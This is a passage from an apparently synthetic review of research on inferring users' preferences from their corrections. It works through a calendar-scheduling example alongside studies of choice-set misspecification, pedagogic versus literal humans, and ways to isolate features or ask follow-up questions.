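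The method can still work, especially in subjects such as mathematics, where a model can search for the correct answer without information about the user's taste. In one test, simulated users pointed out where a mathematical solution went wrong but not how to fix it, and average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a user's complaint helps train a model. They trained two small models on answers by GPT-4o-mini. One set of answers responded only to the original request, and the other also took the complaint into account. Using the complaint improved results in three of four comparisons on a benchmark of short questions, but on longer, more detailed requests it lowered the score in all four, by 4 to 20 points.

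One explanation they offer is that users had already said what they wanted in the detailed requests, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. A complaint often adds a wish that the first request didn't contain. If someone asks for a plot and then says "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", training on the pair teaches the model to add labels unasked. That may suit most people, but they wouldn't want a model that had learned the same way to mention a particular user's dog.

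This makes it important to know how far a correction should apply. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) turn users' corrections of coding assistants into rules that have a limited scope and can be revised. In their tests, assistants with a memory tool that stored what users said still violated 57.5 per cent of the preferences that applied. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), most developers still get feedback on coding assistants largely from old logs, so they can't ask what someone meant.

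Peng and colleagues label each answer from 1 (the user rejected it) to 4 (the user was clearly satisfied) and train a reward model to predict the label. This method doesn't require inventing a second answer for comparison, but it discards any alternative the user named, so an answer can get the same label whether the user called it "too long" or "too short".

They also had to decide which objections to accept. Some users had complained when a chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. These users clearly wanted the chatbot to comply, but the researchers did not want a model to learn that, so they corrected the labels in about 572 such cases, out of a dataset of roughly 186,000. Without these corrections, the smaller of their two reward models preferred the proper refusal in only 28.5 per cent of test cases, down from 90.4 per cent.

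## How far wrong does a learner go if it misreads the choice of alternative?

Salience, custom, conversation and effort can all lead a user to say "10:00, not 8:00", so an assistant will sometimes assume the wrong rule for how the user chose the foil. Some of these mistakes only leave the assistant less certain than it could be, but others teach it the reverse of what the user wants. Most of the evidence comes from simulated people, because the experimenter can know their true reward function. Studies that used real people are labeled as such.

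### Options the person never considered

In Freedman and colleagues' example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper packet, which looks dull but holds more peanuts, will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues call it choice set misspecification when a person picks from one set of options while the robot assumes another. If she picks something outside the set the robot assumed, the robot can tell that its assumption was wrong and should fall back on some safe behaviour. It can't detect the mistake when her choice is also in the assumed set.

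They sort these errors into five classes. The letter A means that the person considered the best option in either set, and B means that she didn't. The number 1 means that the robot assumed only some of her options, 2 that it assumed all of them and more, and 3 that the two sets partly overlap. (B1 is impossible, because someone who considered everything in the robot's set must have considered the best option too.) Applied to the calendar, the classes look like this:

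| Class | How a correction could produce it | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | She compares all the slots and names her favourite, but the assistant compares it only with 8:00 | 0.04 |
| A2 | She thinks of a few hours she usually likes, including her favourite, but the assistant assumes she considered every hour | −0.04 |
| A3 | She considers the customary hours and the assistant assumes the hours closest to 8:00, but her favourite is in both sets | −0.001 |
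| B2 | Only the customary 10:00 comes to mind, though she would prefer 14:00, and the assistant assumes she considered every hour | 0.228 |
| B3 | She compares 10:00 with 8:00, but the assistant compares it only with later hours that she would like better | 2.059 |

The regret figures come from simulations in which people demonstrated whole paths instead of correcting them. A robot had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with lava in some squares, and its reward depended on the lava it touched, the time it took and whether it reached a goal. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in her set, and the robot updated its beliefs with the Boltzmann formula. Regret is how much less reward the robot got by assuming the wrong set than it would have got by knowing the right one. It is negative when the mistake happens to help.

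Reaching the goal was worth 2, so the average regret in B3 was about as large as the loss from missing the goal. But the median regret was zero in every class, and the B3 average reflects a few runs with very large regret, the highest being 24.7. With only 24 runs per class, the small differences between the other classes mean little.

Freedman and colleagues also report entropy change, which they define as the correctly informed robot's uncertainty minus the mistaken robot's. A positive figure should therefore mean that the mistake made the robot overconfident. The average was 0.256 for A1 and −0.256 for A2, and the paper concludes that robots tend to be overconfident when they assume too few options and underconfident when they assume too many.

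This is the opposite of the calendar example, where the assistant became more certain when it assumed the user had considered more hours. If a person always picks the best option, each extra option she supposedly rejected can only rule out more reward functions. The paper's figures would make sense if the researchers had subtracted in the other order, so the direction of this result is doubtful.

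The same doubt applies to the paper's most realistic case. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people can take "goal" to mean "end". She never thought of a path that avoided the lava, so she demonstrated a long one that crossed some of it. The robot assumed that she had rejected the lava-free path. The entropy change was −0.614, which the paper calls underconfidence, and the regret was 0.666, a third of the value of reaching the goal. A calendar user might think only of other times for a meeting and never of replacing it with an email. An assistant that assumed she had rejected the email would overestimate how much she likes meetings.

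### When errors cancel, and when they reverse the truth

Freedman and colleagues prove that some of these errors cancel on average. Suppose a person would pick the same option, c, from either of two choice sets, C₁ and C₂. Let R(C, c) be the reward the robot earns after hearing c and assuming C. If she chose from C₁ and the robot assumes C₂, the regret is R(C₁, c) − R(C₂, c). If she chose from C₂ and the robot assumes C₁, the regret is R(C₂, c) − R(C₁, c). These have the same size and opposite signs, so the average regret is zero when the two mistakes are equally likely. This is why the figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other.

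In the three-slot example, an assistant that mistakes a comparison with 8:00 for a choice among all three slots overestimates the probability of hypothesis A by 18 percentage points. If it makes the reverse mistake, it underestimates that probability by the same amount.

Corrections are unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions. A developer who lists every free hour will nearly always assume too many options, so the errors will mostly be in the same direction. And a user who overlooked her favourite hour would have answered differently if she had thought of it.

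An experiment with real people shows how large a one-sided error can be. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) had 149 Yale students make 50 choices each from random subsets of ten bookshop goods, with each good more likely to appear when its price was higher. A standard model that assumed the students always saw all ten goods estimated the effect of a one-dollar price rise on a good's utility at −0.054. The estimate was −0.173 when the model included data on which goods had been on the screen. Like the robot in the peanut example, the first model treated the effect of what people had seen as evidence of what they liked, even with data from 7,450 choices.

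The robot goes most wrong when the option a person picks is the worst one in the set it assumes she chose from. In one B3 example, the simulated person had only two poor paths to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every other path in the set the robot assumed was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that she wanted a long path with a lot of lava.

This could happen with a correction. Suppose the user prefers later hours, so that 8:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 16:00 are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 to her. She thinks of only 10:00 as an alternative and says "10:00, not 8:00". The assistant initially considers this reward function and its reverse (3, 2, 1 and 0) equally likely, and β is 1.

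| Options the assistant assumes | Class | Probability that she prefers later hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00, 14:00, 16:00 | B3 | 12% |
| 8:00, 10:00, 14:00, 16:00 | B2 | 27% |
| 8:00, 10:00 | Correct | 73% |

The first assistant treats 10:00 as a demonstration of what she wants and ignores what she was objecting to. Adding 8:00 to the set makes the error smaller, but its conclusion is still the opposite of the truth. It reaches the right conclusion only when it leaves out the hours she never considered.

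### What the kind of feedback reveals

A learner can also misread why someone chose this kind of correction over another. When users can give several types of feedback, Jeon and colleagues call the choice between them a meta-choice and treat it as further evidence. For example, switching a robot off reveals more when the person could have redirected it instead than when she had only an off switch.

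They model this in two stages. First, the person picks a type of feedback, and then she picks a particular piece of feedback of that type:

P(type i | r) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ(r)) / Σ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ(r))

P(c | r) = P(type i | r) · P(c | r, type i)

Vᵢ(r) is the reward she can expect from using type i, given how reliably she chooses within it. The parameter β₀ measures how deliberately she chooses between types, and at β₀ = 0 she picks one at random. (The second line assumes that c belongs to only one type.)

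One experiment used a robot that had to reach a goal without touching lava. A simulated person could either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every correction would have led through lava, so switching the robot off was better. A robot that took meta-choice into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, correcting was better, and the same robot learned that reaching the goal was important because the person hadn't switched it off. Its regret was lower than that of a robot that ignored meta-choice, especially when β₀ was high.

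Suppose the user can either delete the 8:00 meeting, which is worth 0 to her, or move it to 10:00 or 14:00. If she wants the meeting, these hours are worth 2 and 1. If she doesn't, they are worth −1 and −2. She prefers 10:00 to 14:00 by one point either way, so the hour she picks doesn't show whether she wants the meeting. But with β and β₀ both at 1, she moves it 85 per cent of the time if she wants it and 22 per cent of the time if she doesn't. When she says "10:00, not 8:00", the probability that she wants the meeting therefore rises from 50 to 79 per cent.

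The inference fails if she never thought of deleting the meeting, or always replies with a new time out of habit. The probability that she wants the meeting should then still be 50 per cent, but an assistant that assumed a β₀ of 3 would put it at 98 per cent.

Jeon and colleagues found the same danger in their simulations. When the person chose between types at random and the robot assumed that she chose deliberately, its beliefs were far from what they should have been, and its expected regret was high. When she chose at least moderately deliberately, an incorrect β₀ did little harm to the robot's beliefs. They conclude that dropping the assumption is safer if people turn out to be poor at choosing between types of feedback.

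The type of feedback people give depends on the task and the effort involved, as well as on what they want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a comparison in which people usually preferred re-ranking a robot's proposals when it had many possible actions, and slightly improving its path when the task was complex. Jeon and colleagues note that people may avoid a type of feedback because it takes more effort. A user on her phone may answer "no" because it is quick to type, so the assistant shouldn't conclude that no other hour would suit her.

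### Assuming that the person is teaching

The communicative view of foils creates a different risk, because the assistant can't be sure whether the user is teaching it or only wants this meeting moved. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer. They call a person "literal" if she just acts on her preferences and "pedagogic" if she acts to teach the robot, and they label each robot by the kind of person it assumes.

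In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, whereas a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The person takes the pavement. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes she is literal puts the probability that grass is allowed at one third, while a robot that assumes she is teaching puts it at zero. Wrongly assuming that she is teaching therefore makes the robot too sure that grass is forbidden, and the opposite mistake leaves it not sure enough.

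Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake leads to a worse result, or at least no better. Let U be the payoff that the person and the robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's guess:

U(teacher, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot responds to a teacher as well as possible. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot responds to a literal person as well as possible.

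The theorem implies that the literal robot's worst result is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's, which is useful because a designer can choose the robot but not the person. It doesn't show that assuming too little teaching is a smaller mistake than assuming too much. Which mistake is worse depends on the task and on how many people teach.

Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations that other researchers had collected from 60 people. Participants moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a penalty. All participants were paid for their own score, and in half of the conditions they were also paid for the score of a learner who would see their demonstration. The robot had to guess which of eight reward functions applied.

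As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot was also at least as accurate as the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot should have had an advantage, because researchers had fitted its model of teaching to these demonstrations.

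One reason may be that people teach in different ways, or forget to. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of participants who weren't asked to teach, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of those who were. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because at 90 per cent the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one.

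A model that mixed teaching with literal behaviour predicted people's actions much better but did not make the robot's guesses more accurate. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better predictions can lead to worse inferences. In the calendar case, suppose the assistant assumes that two types of user are equally common, when the second is really twice as common. Both types say "noon" a third of the time. With these correct rates, the assistant still considers the two types equally likely after hearing "noon". If it wrongly assumes that the second type says "noon" two thirds of the time, it favours that type by two to one, which is right because this error cancels the error about how common the types are. So a developer can't tell whether an assistant interprets its users correctly just from how well it predicts their corrections.

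The mushroom experiment by Sumers and colleagues supports assuming that people are teaching to some extent, but its guides were told to be helpful. A calendar user has no such instructions. In the Tuesday example, an assistant that wrongly assumed the user was teaching became certain about what was bothering her. If it wrongly assumes that she isn't teaching, it stays uncertain and can still ask her.

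### Treating a correction only as a comparison

These results seem to support a cautious policy. When a person says "10:00, not 8:00", the assistant concludes only that 10:00 is probably better than 8:00. It assumes nothing about 14:00, about deleting the meeting, or about whether the person meant to teach it something.

Freedman and colleagues' classes provide an argument for assuming a two-item choice set. If the user compared the two hours and named the best one she thought of, both hours were in her choice set. The assistant's two-item set is then either correct or too small, and the hour she named is the best option in both her set and the assistant's. Any error in the assistant's set must therefore be of class A1, not B2 or B3.

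Freedman and colleagues suggest the opposite, that robots should assume a large choice set, reasoning that this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The advice makes sense for demonstrations, where the robot doesn't know any of the rejected options and a small assumed set might miss them all. But a correction tells the robot one rejected option, the fact. Assuming a large set also produces B2 whenever the user doesn't think of their favourite option, and research on cached values suggests that this is common in unusual situations.

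Developers use both readings. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a correction as a choice among all possible replacements for the robot's path, whereas Larian and colleagues compare the new path only with the old one. *POLAR* (2022), a toolbox for learning preferences in robotics, also treats a user's suggestion as a comparison with the robot's action, but recommends assuming more noise than in an ordinary comparison.

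A learner can eventually find what a person likes best even if she never names it. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, study a system that makes a proposal in each round and receives a somewhat better one from the user. It adds the features of her version to its weights and subtracts those of its own. Suppose her version always achieves at least a fraction α of the improvement that was possible. After T rounds, the average shortfall from her best option is then at most

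2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where w* holds her true weights and R limits the size of the features. The bound shrinks towards zero as T grows, however small α is.

They checked with 16 real students whether people's behaviour yields such improvements. The students answered questions using Google, and the researchers then put the results each student had clicked at the top of the list. Human assessors judged the new ranking better for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent.

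The guarantee depends on the user continuing to suggest improvements. Suppose she values 14:00 at 2 and 10:00 at 1, and the assistant has learned to book 10:00. If she never thinks of 14:00, she will stop correcting the assistant, and the average shortfall will stay at about one point per booking. If she thinks of 14:00 one time in ten and then always asks for it, α is 0.1 on average, and the assistant needs 100 times as many rounds for the same guarantee as with a user who always names her favourite.

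Caution also slows learning when the user chooses carefully. Suppose that hypothesis A is true, rather than B, and that she names the best of the three slots. An assistant that knows she chooses this way needs about seven bookings, on average, to reach odds of 19 to 1 on A. One that treats each correction as a comparison and ignores the times she doesn't correct it needs about 38. If she instead names whichever alternative is most salient, the cautious assistant moves towards a false belief more slowly, but it still moves towards it, as the earlier example of drift showed.

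A learner that reads the correction only as a comparison misses even more of the information in an unusual foil. If hours come to mind partly because the user herself likes them, "14:00, not 8:00" should lower the probability of A from 50 to 19 per cent, but this learner lowers it only to 45 per cent.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that misreading biased behaviour in general can be similarly harmful. In its simulations, people had biases such as short-sightedness and optimism. A robot that mistook such a person for a noisy but unbiased chooser could end up with worse beliefs than if it had learned nothing. But when the robot had the right model of the bias, it often learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person. For example, a rational driver might take the same route whether or not she likes speed, while a short-sighted driver starts to overtake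 only if she likes speed. A robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that ignored the bias. A learner may therefore benefit from even a roughly correct foil-selection rule.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a learner's model of the person has to be. It proves that a tiny error in the model can cause a very large mistake about reward, but the proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the points the learner observes. Under a condition called log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward weights is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person (measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence). Tests with simulated biases and real demonstrations agreed with this more hopeful result. The bound gives little assurance for an assistant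 that assumes the person considered every hour when only one came to mind, because that error is large to begin with.

Comparisons have their own weakness, because people can overlook what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good or because the difference is hard to see. The Bradley-Terry model treats the answers as equally good in both cases. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but only the difference between B and C is obvious. People prefer A to B and A to C 60 per cent of the time each, and B to C 88 per cent of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, and more such votes don't correct this. Xing also found preference cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site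 where people compare chatbots' answers. The cycles were too large to be sampling noise, and no single reward function can reproduce them.

Even the basic claim that the foil is better than the fact can be false, as the robot recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest.

The comparison is still the best starting point when an assistant knows nothing about how its user picks a foil. Under every reading, this meeting should move to 10:00, and the readings differ only over what to book in future. An assistant that stays unsure can learn more later, but if it becomes certain of the wrong reading, it may stop offering the hours that would reveal its mistake.

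Partial knowledge of the choice set supports a conclusion between the two extremes. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume only that a person considered at least κ of n options. If she picks the best of those, her choice must be among the n − κ + 1 best overall. If a user considered at least four of nine hours and chose 10:00, then 10:00 is among her top six. If she may have considered only one, her choice reveals nothing about her preferences. They applied the method to households' choices of car insurance deductibles and found that the model could explain those choices only if more than three in four households had considered just some of the available deductibles. The method usually yields a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate, but the researcher doesn't have to guess which options each household overlooked.

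## How can a learner get more reliable reward information from corrections?

If the assistant treats "10:00, not 8:00" only as a comparison, it avoids the worst mistakes but learns slowly. It could learn more if it knew which feature of the booking the user meant to change and which other hours she considered. Researchers have developed ways to infer both, mostly for robots, but sometimes it is simpler to ask her.

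### Isolating the feature

Someone who pushes a robot's arm down to bring a mug closer to the table may also tilt the mug by accident. The usual learning rule changes the weights on both height and tilt. Losey and colleagues tested a more selective rule, which Bajcsy and the same co-authors first published in 2018. It assumes that a person means to change only one feature with each push, the one that changes most. If a push lowers the mug by 0.4 and tilts it by 0.1, on scales that make the two comparable, the robot updates only the weight on height. It can still learn about tilt from a later push.

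In one simulation, a person wanted the robot to carry a cup lower but also tended to pull it towards her own body. She had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and at 3.56 when it updated one at a time. She needed the extra corrections to undo what she had taught the robot by accident.

Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm. When the robot held the cup both too high and at the wrong angle, the robot that updated one feature at a time got closer to the correct weights. When only the height was wrong, this robot was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the right height, perhaps because it ignored height whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it. In both tasks it changed its weights in the wrong direction less often, but people didn't save a significant amount of time or force. The researchers had told participants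 how each robot learned, so participants may have adapted their pushes.

The rule only works if the robot already knows the relevant features and can measure them on a common scale. The correction "Thursday at 10:00, not Tuesday at 8:00" moves a meeting by two days and two hours, and it isn't obvious which change is bigger. The biggest change may also be a side effect, like the stretching of the grocery bag in the earlier example.

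### Changing the scene instead of the robot

When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table's edge, takes a longer path and changes posture. Any of these could be what she wanted. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that she move the laptop instead. Their system, FERRET, replays the robot's motion unchanged while the person rearranges the objects until she finds the motion acceptable. Since the path and the posture stay the same, they can't explain the edit.

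FERRET learns from traces, sequences that start where a problem is at its worst and end where it is gone. A neural network learns a score that falls along each trace, using a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model. In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop, but only the laptop mattered. When the robot moved in the traces, all the models learned to avoid the area where the two objects had stood, rather than the laptop itself. One model learned roughly the right thing when the laptop moved in the traces instead. The researchers had already picked out the relevant relations for this model by giving it each object's position relative to the robot's hand. Two models that had to learn the relations avoided too wide an area.

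Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and have yet to run a user study, so the results show what a learner could do with ideal edits, not what edits people would make. Their claim that only the moved object can explain an edit is also a little too strong. Moving the laptop changes its distance from the cup and the table's edge as well as from the robot, so the edit identifies the object but not what was wrong with its position. People may also choose objects for reasons unrelated to their preferences. A laptop is easier to move than a table, just as 10:00 may be easier to think of than 14:00.

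A calendar assistant could do something similar by keeping the meeting at 8:00 and asking what would make that time acceptable. If the user answers "a video call", the commute is probably the problem. The assistant couldn't learn this from the correction "10:00, not 8:00", and the answer also helps it schedule meetings on days when she works from home.

### Inferring what the person considered

Suppose Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can only reach through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows every route will conclude that she prefers fast food. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, use this example to argue that a learner should infer what a person wants together with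 how she understands the situation, which they call her construal:

P(r, k | d) ∝ P(d | r, k) · P(r, k)

Here r is the reward function, k is the construal and d is what she did. Ordinary reward inference fixes k at the true situation and estimates only r.

One test of this used simulated people who walked through mazes to a pink or a yellow goal. Some walls had gaps, which some of the people didn't notice. In the hardest scenario, a person preferred pink but went to yellow in two of three mazes, because she could reach pink there only through gaps she hadn't noticed. The reward-only learner confidently concluded that she preferred yellow, while the learner that also inferred her construal correctly concluded that she preferred pink.

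A hundred human participants watched the same paths. In the hardest scenario, 70 per cent correctly inferred that the person preferred pink, and in the other three at least 98 per cent were right. Their judgements correlated at .970 with the joint learner's and at .757 with the reward-only learner's. But these correlations cover only four scenarios, and the difference comes mainly from the hardest one. The instructions also warned participants that people might overlook the gaps, so the study shows that people can allow for someone's limited understanding, but not that they would do so unprompted.

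For a correction, the construal could be the set of hours the user considered. Under hypothesis A she likes 10:00 best, and under hypothesis B she likes 14:00 best. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that she always considers all three slots or only ever compares 10:00 with 8:00. If her first five replies are all "10:00, not 8:00", the probability of A rises to 76 per cent. An assistant that was sure she considered every slot would put it at over 99 per cent. The joint learner is more cautious because it also becomes 85 per cent confident that she never considers 14:00.

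This only works if the assistant's list of possible construals includes the right one. Rane and colleagues wrote their list by hand and acknowledge that doing so would not be enough outside the laboratory. The maze in which the pink goal was easy to reach also helped their learner. Similarly, unless the user at some point chooses with 14:00 in front of her, the assistant may never find out whether she dislikes that hour or overlooks it.

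An assistant that has to guess which options a person had should probably assume too few rather than too many. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, analyse a person who always demonstrates the best path she can. They prove that a robot that overestimates what she can do may become certain of the wrong reward function, whereas one that underestimates it will, at worst, learn nothing. The proof requires either the assumed or the actual set of options to contain the other, so it doesn't cover sets that only partly overlap. Its finding that assuming too many options makes a robot overconfident supports the suspicion that Freedman and colleagues' entropy figures have the wrong sign.

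One method compares each demonstration only with variations that the person could easily have produced, such as a slightly clumsier path or one that needs fewer joystick commands. In one task, ten students tried to carry a cup upright with a robot arm that tilted it whenever the arm moved sideways. One robot assumed that the students could have demonstrated any path, and it learned to tilt the cup too. The robot that used the easier variations concluded that the students wanted the cup upright, because those variations tilted it even more than their demonstrations did.

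For "10:00, not 8:00", the smallest set the assistant can learn anything from is the two hours she mentioned. It could add hours it has good reason to think she considered, such as those in a list on her screen. But it can't discover the set just by waiting for her to name everything in it, because people rarely choose options they like less. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that someone who can demonstrate either a good path or a bad one, with rewards one point apart and β at 5, has at most a 29 per cent chance of showing the bad one even once in 50 demonstrations.

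### Noticing when no explanation fits

Sometimes the person cares about something the learner doesn't represent. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimates how well it can explain each correction and learns less from those it can't explain well. It does this by inferring β, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann formula, instead of fixing it in advance. If a person's behaviour looks unreliable under every reward function the robot can represent, the robot may be missing a feature.

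For a push, they estimate β as

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and λ is the penalty for effort. Suppose the robot knows about height but not about tilt, and someone pushes a mug sideways to straighten it. As a way of changing the mug's height, this push wastes a lot of effort, so the estimate of β is low. The robot converts the estimate into a probability that its features explain the push, and multiplies the usual change in its weights by that probability.

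In one example, a person straightened a mug, and a robot with a fixed β wrongly changed its weight on height and began to move erratically. A robot that estimated β mostly avoided this.

The researchers also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand. When people kept the cup away from a laptop, a feature included in the robot's model, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right reward function. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the model didn't include, its confidence was low. But after the researchers changed the starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop. Its confidence could also be too low. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's definition of the feature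 favoured lowering it immediately, so the robot interpreted sensible demonstrations as careless.

A learner could easily repeat the mistake about the laptop with foils. In the earlier example of drift, the B user's most common reply is "10:00", and she gives it about as often as the assistant expects from an A user, so it fits the wrong explanation almost perfectly. The assistant would notice a problem only if it also counted how often she said "14:00" or nothing.

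The learner also can't work out what it is missing from low confidence alone. Bobu and colleagues note that a robot may mistake a missing feature for ordinary human error, particularly if its model is flexible enough to explain almost anything. When confidence is low, it makes sense for the learner to get more information from the person.

### Asking a follow-up question

If the user only says "no", the assistant can ask what meeting time she would have preferred. Her answer gives it an alternative to compare with the time it chose, but she may still name the first hour that comes to mind. If she says 10:00, the assistant can check whether that is her favourite by moving the meeting there and asking, "14:00 is also free. Would you prefer that?"

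With β at 1, an A user sticks with 10:00 with probability 0.73 and a B user with probability 0.27. Her answer therefore multiplies or divides the odds on A by 2.7. The result depends on what the assistant concluded from the original correction:

| Reading of "10:00, not 8:00" | Probability of A before the question | If she keeps 10:00 | If she prefers 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient and better than 8:00, corrections only | 51% | 74% | 28% |
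| Better than 8:00 | 55% | 77% | 31% |
| Best of the three slots | 73% | 88% | 50% |

The question is useful because the assistant chose the two options, so the options she was comparing are known. Her answer doesn't settle which reading of the correction is right. If none of the readings can be trusted, the assistant can ignore the correction when estimating her favourite hour and use only the answer, which would put the probability of A at 73 or 27 per cent. Starting from even odds, the answer provides 0.16 bits of information, compared with 0.0003 for the correction under the salience reading.

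Asking "Is 10:00 your favourite, or just better than 8:00?" would be less effective than naming 14:00, because a user who hasn't thought of 14:00 may sincerely answer that 10:00 is her favourite. If half of users think of 14:00 when they hear this question, the answer "my favourite" multiplies the odds on A by only 1.4. Naming 14:00 reminds her of that hour but doesn't help with hours that neither she nor the assistant mentions, so the assistant should pick a third option that she might well like but probably wouldn't think of.

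Questions take up the user's time, so the assistant has to decide when one is worth asking. Under the salience reading, her answer improves each later booking by 0.22 points on average. If the interruption is as bad for her as losing one point, the improvement outweighs it after five bookings. Under the best-of-three reading, her answer has no practical value, because even if she chose 14:00, the two hypotheses would only be tied and the assistant would have no reason to stop booking 10:00. An assistant that is too confident about how she chose her foil will therefore not ask the question that could correct it.

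These figures also assume that she makes a fresh judgement when she answers. If she sticks with 10:00 because she has just asked for it, or because she wants the conversation to end, her answer adds less information. If her answer reflects her team's custom, the assistant still needs to ask why she prefers that hour.

A learner can combine corrections with preferences, in which a person compares two given options. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey describe an algorithm that learns from all three kinds of feedback without assuming that the robot already knows something about the task.

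### Predicting the alternative instead of asking

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried to predict people's foils, the alternatives they have in mind, in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. In their experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Some received explanations of why the AI's choice was better than the one "many people" would make. The researchers predicted that choice with a model trained on other laypeople's answers.

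They then tested how well participants chose exercises without the AI, adjusting for how well they had done at the start:

| Explanation during training | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own stated choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

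People learned significantly more when the AI contrasted its choice with a predicted one than when it only gave reasons for its own. The predicted contrast had only a marginally significant advantage over a contrast with a random exercise, and it did not differ reliably from a contrast with the person's own choice. Participants who had to state their choice first felt less competent and less in control than those who saw a predicted one. Asking users to state their foils may have the same effect, although the AI in this study then explained why the participant's choice was worse, which a calendar assistant needn't do.

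The experiment was about teaching people rather than learning their preferences, but an assistant could use a similar model to predict which hour most users would name in a given situation, and so judge how unusual this user's reply is. However, Buçinca and colleagues trained their model on what people chose, which reflects both what came to mind and what they thought best. An assistant that attributed these choices entirely to salience would overcorrect and discard some of the evidence about preferences. Laypeople's choices also varied widely, so a model of the average person may predict an individual's foil poorly. Language models could make the prediction instead, but those that Besch and Gerstenberg tested matched people's foils unevenly.

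### Measuring how people choose a foil

Researchers would need to observe people's corrections and measure their preferences separately to set the saliences properly. Besch and Gerstenberg, who report little earlier work on the foils of why-questions, come closest to this design. But their participants chose among prepared foils for someone else's question, and the experiment didn't measure which outcome they preferred. Most of the robot studies assigned people a goal, and chat logs rarely include an independent record of what users wanted. None of these studies measures preferences, expectations and norms separately and then lets people correct an AI freely.

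An experiment could have an assistant schedule a paid video interview for each participant. In the first session, participants would compare pairs of possible hours until the researchers could rank all nine and estimate how strongly each person preferred one to another. A week later, the assistant would propose an hour, and participants could accept it or object in their own words. The interview would take place at the hour they ended up with, so they would have a reason to care. The delay is necessary because ranking nine hours brings all of them to mind. Half of the participants could do the ranking after the correction instead, which would help check whether a week is long enough.

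Separate groups would judge which hour the assistant was likely to propose, which hours are usual for interviews, and which are considerate to ask for, so that one judgement doesn't influence another. Preferences have to come from the people who make the corrections, because preferences differ from person to person.

People often like what is usual, so the researchers would also need to vary the two independently. They could show some participants a calendar in which most interviews start at 10:00 and others one in which most start at 11:00, and randomise the hour that the assistant proposes. Take someone who likes 14:00 best and prefers every hour from 9:00 to 15:00 to both 8:00 and 16:00. The main rules predict different replies:

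| What the person names | Proposed 8:00, usual 10:00 | Proposed 16:00, usual 10:00 | Proposed 8:00, usual 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her favourite hour | 14:00 | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| The usual hour | 10:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
| The nearest hour she likes better | 9:00 | 15:00 | 9:00 |

The researchers could test the communicative view by telling half the participants that the assistant will schedule ten more interviews for them. If people correct the assistant to teach it, this group should state a rule, such as "after lunch", more often than the other group.

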